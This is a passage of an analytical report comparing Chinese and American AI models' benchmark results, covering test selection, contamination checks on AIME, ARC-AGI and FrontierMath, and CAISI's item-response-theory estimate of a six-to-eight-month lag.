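| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

Of the four types of test, K3 does worst in reasoning and knowledge, which has the fewest tests. If the four types counted equally, K3's share of wins against GPT-5.6 Sol would fall from 54% to 46%, so which model looks better depends on the mix of tests. Five of K3's 19 wins over Sol are by less than a point.

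scaling01 also listed what the 35 scores leave out. They include no long-context tests, no cybersecurity, biology or chemistry tests, and no serious mathematics. Nor do they measure how many tokens K3 needs. Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Later in July UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well below the leading American models at hacking.

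Outside testers confirmed K3's strength in the areas that Moonshot's list emphasises. K3 ranked first on Arena's web-development leaderboard. On the official DeepSWE leaderboard, with a standard agent, it scored 67.3, almost the same as the 67.5 Moonshot got with its own harness. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its index, behind Fable 5 and Sol, but that index is similarly weighted towards these areas. scaling01 estimates that agentic and short coding tasks make up 58% of its weight. By September, newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

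Some comparisons with Fable 5 measure a blend of two models. When Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, but Moonshot AI disclosed in a later model card that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on 35% of the tasks. The blended score fairly reflects what a customer would get, but it probably understates what Fable 5 can do.

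The model card expanded the list to 50 scores, many of them from outside testers such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. K3 now led Opus 4.8 on 47 of the 50, GPT-5.6 Sol on 32 of 49 and Fable 5 on 16 of 46. Moonshot also revised some launch figures. Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score rose from 84.6 to 88.0, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. Two of K3's own scores rose enough to turn losses to Sol into wins. Moonshot chose which outside results to include, but it did add at least one test on which K3 trailed, a set of research-level physics problems called CritPt, where K3 scored 23.4 to Sol's 32.3.

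Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so part of the exaggeration came from the press. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot claimed K3 "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8, Sol and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's post used those words about one experiment, in which the models had up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of code for graphics processors.

### How far to trust the fixed list

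Fixing the list in advance stops a tester from dropping tests after seeing the scores, but someone still has to choose the tests. In combining V4 Pro's results, CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five subject areas. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. A tester who cared mainly about science and mathematics could just as honestly have fixed a different list in advance and found V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6.

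DeepSeek has reason to run tests outside CAISI's list, which has no test of Chinese. Many of DeepSeek's customers use the model to write Chinese, and in the company's internal comparison on everyday writing tasks, V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% to 34.1%, with the rest presumably ties.

CAISI's commitment is also hard to verify, because CAISI announced it alongside the results. CAISI refers readers to an earlier DeepSeek evaluation for descriptions of five of the nine tests, so it had apparently used those five before V4 Pro existed. The other four seem newer and include the three on which V4 Pro did worst. CAISI may have added them simply because the older tests had become too easy for strong models.

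CAISI changed its list again in July. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench, without explaining why. This seems unlikely to be an attempt to make Chinese models look bad, because ARC-AGI-2 was one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. SemiAnalysis argues that testers shouldn't measure every model with one fixed set of tests, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. If that's right, testers have to keep replacing tests, and they have discretion over each replacement.

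Outsiders can't check whether PortBench's tasks suit some models' habits better than others or whether its hidden test cases are fair, because CAISI, which wrote the benchmark, keeps the tasks private. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but its July report has only a short paragraph. The public DeepSWE scores give PortBench's results some indirect support. Both benchmarks rank GPT-5.5 first (67 on DeepSWE, 78 on PortBench), Opus 4.8 second (59 and 61) and GLM-5.2 third (46.2 and 42). On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 comes out ahead of GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.2 is still last of the three.

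CAISI may not be neutral either. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. CAISI's parent agency announced the earlier evaluation under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI has also published findings that favour the Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and judged GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

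The July evaluation gave the American models an advantage because CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off. This avoids refusals but makes the models stronger than the versions the public can use. The advantage is probably largest in the hacking tests and much smaller in PortBench or mathematics.

Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai appears to have answered CAISI's findings in public.

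### Whether American developers choose their tests too

American developers also choose which scores go into their launch charts, so they can flatter their models in the same way. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, FrontierScience and PUMaC, and loses on the other six tests. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore each publish an accurate chart in which its own model wins every test. Z.ai could do the same for GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.8 with GPQA, OTIS-AIME and SMT, although GLM-5.2 leads by 2.1 points or less on each.

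There is no good evidence on whether American companies choose their tests less selectively than Chinese ones. CAISI checked the claims of DeepSeek and Z.ai against its own results, but it didn't do the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's launch charts in either evaluation. The gaps on PortBench are good evidence that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were behind the American models, but they can't show that Chinese developers are more selective.

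## Scores on new and hidden questions

To find out whether a model learned a test's questions in training, testers need questions it can't have seen, because rerunning the test or fixing the list of tests in advance can't reveal this. A model that learned an old test should score lower on new questions of the same difficulty, while a model that works out the answers should score about the same on both.

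In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, an American data company, wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school arithmetic problems matched to an older public test, GSM8K. A Yi model from the Chinese startup 01.AI had the largest drop between the old test and the new one, losing 8 points, or a quarter of its score. Yi is now obsolete, and its result doesn't show how DeepSeek's or Alibaba's current models would do. Later testers have used the same idea. Some wait for new questions, such as this year's exam papers or the latest bug reports, which the coding benchmark SWE-rebench gathers from public software projects. Others write their own questions and keep them secret.

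### The same exam a year later

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) sets strong high-school students 30 new problems every year. The 2025 exam was about as hard as the 2024 one, and human contestants did 4% better on it. A model's percentage fall between the two is:

fall = (2024 score − 2025 score) / 2024 score × 100

The table covers 19 models tested on Artificial Analysis's harness. Kimi K2-Instruct, for example, fell from 69.6 to 49.5, a drop of 20.1 points, or 28.9%.

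| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Points lost | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.2 | 26.0 | 13.2 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2-Instruct | 69.6 | 49.5 | 20.1 | 28.9 |
| MiniMax-M1 80k | 84.7 | 61.0 | 23.7 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 69.3 | 57.0 | 12.3 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 89.3 | 76.0 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 84.0 | 82.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
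| **Western** | | | | |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 15.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 34.7 | 9.0 | 20.6 |
| Magistral Medium | 73.6 | 64.9 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 82.3 | 73.3 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3 | 56.3 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| o4-mini (high) | 94.0 | 90.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 75.7 | 73.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
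| o3 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3 | 92.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 87.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Nova Premier | 17.0 | 17.3 | −0.3 | −1.8 |

The Chinese models' scores fell by 21% on average and the Western models' by 10.4%. Chance would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time (p = 0.09), so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference is similar when only the strongest models are compared, at 9 percentage points instead of 11.

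Results vary widely within each group. Qwen3's score barely fell, while GPT-4o's fell 60%, though that was only nine points from a starting score of 15. GPT-4o also raises the average Western decline, which would be 5.9% without it. The median decline was 21.2% for the Chinese models and 3.7% for the Western ones, a wider gap than between the averages. In points, the Chinese models lost 13.7 on average and the Western ones 4.5. A Welch's t-test gives about a 1% probability of a difference that large arising by chance, but it treats every row as independent, and five of the seven Chinese rows come from two companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

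The pattern is similar among models with similar starting scores. DeepSeek R1 0528 lost 13.3 points from a starting score of 89.3, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one or two points from almost the same score. MiniMax-M1 lost 23.7 points from a 2024 score of 84.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9.0 from 82.3. Qwen3 started between those two and lost 2.0, so whatever caused the drops for MiniMax and DeepSeek did not affect all Chinese developers.

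Individual models' scores are noisy. Kimi K2 and Kimi K2-Instruct are probably the same model, and their 2024 scores are almost identical, but their 2025 scores differ by 7.5 points. Each exam also has only 30 problems. If the problems are a random sample, a model with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 9 points on one exam and about 13 points on the difference between two. Kimi K2-Instruct's fall is only 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. All the models took the same two exams, so an unlucky set of problems would have lowered most of their scores together, which makes the comparison between groups sounder than any one model's fall. But the exams could still have suited some models better than others. AI models struggle with combinatorics, for instance, so a year with more of it could lower their scores even if humans found the exam no harder.

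Two other groups ran models on both exams and found smaller differences. In tests by GAIR, a research lab in Shanghai, Chinese models' scores fell by 19.4% and Western models' by 15.6%. In Vals AI's tests the falls were 11.2% and 10.8%, and excluding Meta's models widens the difference only to about 2 points. Both groups tested many weak models, which adds noise, so Artificial Analysis's figures probably deserve more weight. Some Chinese models from 2025 very likely did worse on new problems, but the typical effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten percentage points.

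Some models may have trained on both exams, since the 2025 questions were public by 12 February 2025, before most of the models in the table came out. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, whose scores fell most, came out in 2024 and couldn't have seen the 2025 exam. OpenAI's o1 also dates from 2024, but its score fell by only 3.9%, so release dates can't explain all the differences. A small fall in a later model such as Qwen3 or Grok 4 is therefore weak evidence that it learned nothing from the older exam. Even the 2025 problems weren't entirely new, since close equivalents of several were already online.

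### Exams from 2026

Newer exams are now too easy to repeat the comparison well. In AlphaNeural's table of AIME 2026 scores, four Chinese models score between 94.6 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 99.2 (GLM-5.2), and three American models score between 95.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) and 98.3 (GPT-5.5). One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best and worst models are less than two problems apart.

The same table has scores for two rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, in November 2025 and February 2026. From the first round to the second, the five Chinese models' scores fell by 2.2% on average and the three American models' by 2.5%. GLM-5.1 fell the most, from 94.0 to 82.6, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 94.8 to 87.3, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max scored slightly higher in February. The 2025 gap doesn't appear in these figures, but they are weaker evidence than the AIME comparison because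 the two rounds aren't matched for difficulty and the scores probably come from the developers.

### Puzzles with hidden answers

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so remembering old puzzles should help little with new ones. At least two untrained volunteers solved each puzzle.

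In March 2026 Kimi K2.5 scored 12% on the 120 semi-private puzzles, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 scored 5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 31% in late 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Later Chinese models have done much better. The scores below, in percent, come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. ARC-AGI-1 is an easier set of puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that the model has to explore to find out what to do.

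| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| Kimi K3 | July | 94.5 | 60.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August | 90.5 | 61.3 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 87.5 | 42.4 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 91.0 | 65.8 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 94.5 | 72.9 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| **American** | | | | |
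| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

The best Chinese score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 12% to 78.1% in about seven months. Part of the rise came from a new generation of models, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro also improved, from 46% in CAISI's April test of the preview to 61.3% in August. The gap to the best American model shrank from 32 points in July to 17 in October, partly because the leading models were already above 90% and had little room to improve. DeepSeek's October score is close to the 79% CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 in April, so DeepSeek was roughly six months behind on this test.

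DeepSeek's October model scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a month after GPT-6 scored 99.95%. The American models had only just made that jump. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, two months before GPT-6, and DeepSeek's model was still below that score a little over three months later. These results don't show how long DeepSeek will need to make the same jump.

The harness may account for some of the difference. ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-3 with a plain standard harness and sometimes also with one that uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning between steps, and it reports the two sets of scores separately. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues verified a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having the model refine its answers repeatedly, though the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

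Reasoning effort matters even more for Kimi K3, which scored 60.4% at maximum effort, 55.0% at high effort and 12.4% at low. ARC Prize runs each test only once, and a score near 60% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Kimi K3, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash are therefore too close to rank.

### How secret the hidden puzzles are

ARC Prize requires every provider that receives the 120 puzzles to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some questions may leak over time. It tests open-weight models through the developer's own service when there is one, so DeepSeek and Moonshot could benefit from a leak in the same way as OpenAI.

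ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on its semi-private puzzles with scores on the public ones, which anyone can train on. A model that has learned only the public puzzles should do noticeably better on them. If the difference shrinks over time, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved 68 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (about 57%) at maximum effort, compared with 60.4% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize considers the two sets closely matched in difficulty, so K3 appears not to have memorised the public puzzles.

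Chollet and colleagues found signs that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had practised on similar puzzles. The test represents each grid as rows of digits and doesn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had done this on purpose, or how much it raised the score.

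Practice can raise a model's score even on puzzles it has never seen. In the 2025 ARC Prize competition, the winning team, NVARC, trained its system on large numbers of artificial puzzles and scored 24% on a separate, fully private set. That was twice what Kimi K2.5 scored on the semi-private set the following March, although NVARC's system is not more capable in general. The same kind of practice could account for some of the improvement in Chinese scores since March and some of the American lead.

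### Unpublished research mathematics

FrontierMath tests much harder mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the set has 338 problems, including 43 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. Epoch has published only twelve, so models can't have learned the rest from web pages.

Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch's data. Because the score is based on 41 unpublished problems, it has a standard error of nearly 8 points, far too small to explain a gap of about 50. K3 led Arena's web-development ranking that month, so it was not weak in general, but Moonshot's launch table left out mathematics, the subject where it was weak.

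OpenAI has an advantage on FrontierMath that could matter here, because it paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI was slow to make this clear, and in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* it promised to tell the public and contributing mathematicians about such agreements from the start. In the original version of Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20.

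There is little sign that this access raised OpenAI's scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. It therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI could see. These counts are small, but a model that had trained on the visible problems should do better on those. Anthropic's models also score far above K3, though only OpenAI has this access.

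Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists reasons why OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores may differ from Epoch's: a stronger harness, more computing time, or a different subset of the problems. Comparisons between K3 and American models should therefore use Epoch's runs for both.

Keeping problems secret also makes errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and outsiders could hardly have learned this from the twelve public ones. Epoch's figures for K3, which came out in July, are from after that correction, so scores from before June are not comparable with them.

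### Hidden questions in Chinese

Chinese models do not trail on every hidden test. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a private bank of more than 220,000 questions from Chinese university exams, built by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each model answers 1,000 questions drawn at random, about 100 from each of ten subjects, and is never shown the correct answers. GPT-4o marks each response from 0 to 3, and its marks agree with those of human experts about 90% of the time.

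| Model | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro (ByteDance) | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 90.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 |

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose scores fell sharply on the 2025 AIME, both beat GPT-5 on questions drawn at random from a private bank. This suggests that their published scores did not come mostly from memorising benchmarks.

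This test favours Chinese models, however. The questions are in Chinese, and many test knowledge more than reasoning. Gaps in subject knowledge caused 47.7% of the errors that Zhang and colleagues analysed, and faulty reasoning caused 10.1%. The question bank is private, but it consists of real exam questions and variations on them, and some of the originals may well have been online. Chinese developers would benefit most from this, because they probably train on more Chinese web pages than American developers do. The scores are also bunched near 90, which leaves little room for a stronger model to stand out. GPT-5 is only 2.4 points below Qwen3 235B.

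### Why a fall in scores doesn't prove contamination

A simple model gives an idea of how much memorising the AIME results would require. Suppose a model has learned a share c of the 2024 problems and always gets those right, and that it solves the rest as often as it solves new ones. Then:

old score = c + (1 − c) × new score

For Kimi K2-Instruct, 0.696 = c + (1 − c) × 0.495, where c is the share of problems memorised. This gives c ≈ 0.40, or 12 of the 30 problems. GPT-4o's score fell by 60%, but it would need to have memorised only about three problems. MiniMax-M1's score fell by 28%, and it would need to have memorised about 18. The percentage fall is therefore a poor guide to how much a model memorised. The implied share averages 33% for the Chinese models in the table and 16% for the Western ones.

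Those figures are correct only if memorising caused the whole fall, and at least two other causes would produce the same scores. The model might have practised on imitations of past AIME papers, which would prepare it better for the kinds of problem in the 2024 exam than for new kinds in 2025, even if it had never seen a 2024 question. Or it might be weaker at reasoning, able to solve standard problems but not unusual ones, which happened to be more common in the 2025 exam. In that case the published score would be genuine.

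More direct checks can separate these explanations, and they have found contamination in both American and Chinese models. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid one answer option in questions from MMLU, a public knowledge test, and asked GPT-4 to fill in the missing text. GPT-4 reproduced the option exactly more than half the time, far more often than guessing could explain. Zhang and colleagues also cite a check in which Qwen-1.8B, a small early Alibaba model, reproduced strings of text from two public mathematics tests, including 25 exact matches from the test questions of one of them.

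Testers can also read what a model writes while it works, looking for signs that it had memorized the solutions. Migdał (2026) did this in August when rerunning a benchmark based on the popular puzzle game *Baba Is You*, after a wave of releases that included DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GLM-5.3. Migdał found no such signs, in contrast to SWE-bench Verified, so a well-known test is not always contaminated. But a clean transcript is weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because a model can use a memorized solution without showing this in its transcript.

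On ARC-AGI, Chinese models score much like a small American model. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and 61.3%. DeepSeek's score probably fell between the two because the newer puzzles are harder, which lowers scores more for any model below the frontier. If the drop were a sign of training on the test, the same would apply to Claude, whose score fell by a similar amount.

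## CAISI's estimate of the lag

DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but well behind it at hacking, so its overall distance from the frontier depends on how a tester combines the results. CAISI combined them with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for marking exams, and estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

### From exam marking to an ability score

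CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of passes and failures. It gives a high difficulty to a task that only the strongest models solve.

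This is the one-parameter version of the theory, also known as the Rasch model, which describes each task only by its difficulty. Fuller versions also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicted results well.

The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. For example, V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated its score on the full set from those results. CAISI also includes results from older benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, which help place older models on the same scale. Its May 2026 chart, published with the V4 Pro evaluation, uses data from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

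CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 80% of tasks has odds of 4 to 1. For two models that are D points apart:

odds ratio = 10^(D / 400)

CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference gives an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are about 14 times lower, so it should solve about 22% of those tasks.

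The same 460 points can mean a much smaller gap in success rates on other tasks. V4 Pro should solve about 88% of tasks when GPT-5.5 solves 99%, and about 1% when GPT-5.5 solves 10%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these easy, middling and very hard tasks, GPT-5.5 would average 63% and V4 Pro 37%. The odds ratio between those averages is only about three, although it is 14 on each task. The difference between two models' average scores on a benchmark is therefore usually smaller than CAISI's points suggest.

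### Three tests produce most of the gap

In May CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. These weights matter a great deal because, in the Rasch model, an AI model's total score contains all the information needed to estimate its ability, as the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains in detail. If two AI models take the same tasks, their ranking depends only on the weighted number each one solves.

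As expected, a simple weighted average of the nine published scores puts the models in roughly the same order as CAISI's fit, although the fit also uses the older benchmarks. The scores below are percentages.

| Subject area | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 minus V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 32.0 | 46.0 | 71.0 | 39.0 |
| Software engineering | 59.0 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 82.0 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 5.5 |
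| Abstract reasoning | 46.0 | 63.0 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| Mathematics | 96.3 | 93.7 | 98.3 | 2.0 |
| Average | 63.1 | 70.7 | 83.1 | 20.0 |
| CAISI's score in points | 800 | 999 | 1260 | 460 |

The five gaps in the last column happen to add up to 100, so each is also that area's percentage share of the total. Hacking and abstract reasoning, with one test each, together account for 72% of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs, accounts for another 17%.

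Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, made this criticism two weeks after the evaluation came out. They attributed the large difference in points to the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and the figures above support this. Without these three tests, and with the remaining areas weighted equally, V4 Pro averages 84.1 and Opus 4.6 averages 84.7. V4 Pro would then be about level with a model that was two months old, as DeepSeek's own scores suggested.

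However, leaving out the tests on which a model does worst biases the assessment. The strong models' scores also differ most on these three tests, and hardly differ on the mathematics tests.

A single ability score can't represent a model that is good at some things and poor at others. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), explaining results often requires several dimensions of ability and difficulty rather than one of each. V4 Pro seems to be uneven in this way. A 460-point deficit fits its hacking score much better than its SWE-bench Verified score, which was only seven points below GPT-5.5's.

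### CAISI's reports so far

CAISI has given an overall lag for only two Chinese models.

| Published | Chinese model | CAISI's comparison | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American models on almost every test | Not given |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic tasks | Not given |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
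| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking only | Not given |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST announced that the largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its lag depended heavily on the subject. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2, against 66.7 for Opus 4, which was released more than five months earlier. On a set of Stanford mathematics problems it scored 93.1, slightly above GPT-5, which was released three months earlier.

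CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, had similar overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out and seven months old when CAISI published its assessment in July. The six-month figure is comparable with the eight months for V4 Pro, because both measure the lag at the Chinese model's release.

The Kimi K3 assessment placed the model only on a chart of hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a wider margin of error than the other models because its position was based on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted.

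CAISI does not appear to have published an overall lag for any Chinese model since GLM-5.2. By October 2026 the centre had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### Whether CAISI found a widening gap

Many readers took the V4 Pro evaluation as evidence that China was falling further behind. The Decoder reported that, according to CAISI, the gap "keeps widening", and Brand and Lambert summarised the result similarly. The widening comes from CAISI's chart, where separate straight lines through the leading American and Chinese models move apart. In its text, CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months".

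If both lines are straight and the American one is steeper, the lag in months grows along with the gap in points. If the American line rises by b points a month and the Chinese line by d, the lag grows by 1 − d/b months each month. With an American rise of 50 points a month and a Chinese rise of 40, it would grow by 0.2 months each month, or 2.4 months a year. CAISI doesn't report the slopes in either evaluation, or a test of whether they differ.

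CAISI probably fitted the Chinese line to only a few models. It explained in July that it fits each line only to reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 onwards, that beat every earlier model from the same country. Of the Chinese models evaluated in the reports CAISI had published by May, five seem to qualify: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro, and Kimi K2 Thinking.

If those five were the only Chinese models in the fit, V4 Pro, the latest, would strongly affect the slope. Given the five release dates, a V4 Pro score 100 points higher would make the Chinese line about 6 points a month steeper, and a different choice of tests could easily move the score by that much. The American frontier rose by roughly 57 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, assuming that GPT-5 scored about the same as V4 Pro, so the steeper Chinese line would reduce the growth of the lag by about 1.3 months a year.

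A new American model can also widen the gap in points without changing the lag. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, or about three times lower odds, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5. V4 Pro would still have been eight months behind if OpenAI had never released GPT-5.5, because the lag depends on the age of GPT-5.

The July result points towards a shorter lag. The lag was six months when GLM-5.2 came out, but it would have grown to about ten if no Chinese model had improved on V4 Pro by then.

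Part of that improvement may come from the change of tests. GLM-5.2 scored within about a point of V4 Pro on average in software, science and mathematics, and its only clear lead was in hacking, where it scored 39 to V4 Pro's estimated 32. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. The July fit used 15 benchmarks and left out ARC-AGI-2, which had been its own subject area in May. If CAISI still weighted subject areas equally, hacking counted for a quarter of the total in July instead of a fifth. The lag also moves in jumps, because CAISI matches each Chinese model with the most similar American one, and a small gain can shift the match to a model released months later.

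The two estimates suggest a lag of six to eight months in the first half of 2026, but they are based on different sets of tests, so they can't establish whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

### The statistical margin of error

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score as 800 ± 28, a 95% interval. At 57 points a month, 28 points is about half a month of American progress. The eight-month estimate is less certain than this suggests, because the interval covers only uncertainty within CAISI's model and its chosen tests, not how much the score would change with other tests or weightings. Leaving out three tests moves the estimated lag by about six months.

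The method may also be unreliable when few models are tested. Exams usually have far more students than questions, while AI tests have few models and thousands of tasks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated results under 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks, and tried four ways of fitting the statistical models. The traditional ways could become impractical on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

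CAISI's 35 models are a small group compared with the people who take a typical exam, and leading models tend to cluster. The Rasch model may be less affected by this than more complicated versions, since it has fewer quantities to estimate. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, warns in its guidance on AI testing that more elaborate statistical models can give more precise estimates but need additional assumptions. The weighted average puts V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the same order as CAISI's fit, so their ranking at least doesn't depend on which of the two methods is used.

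### Political pressure on CAISI

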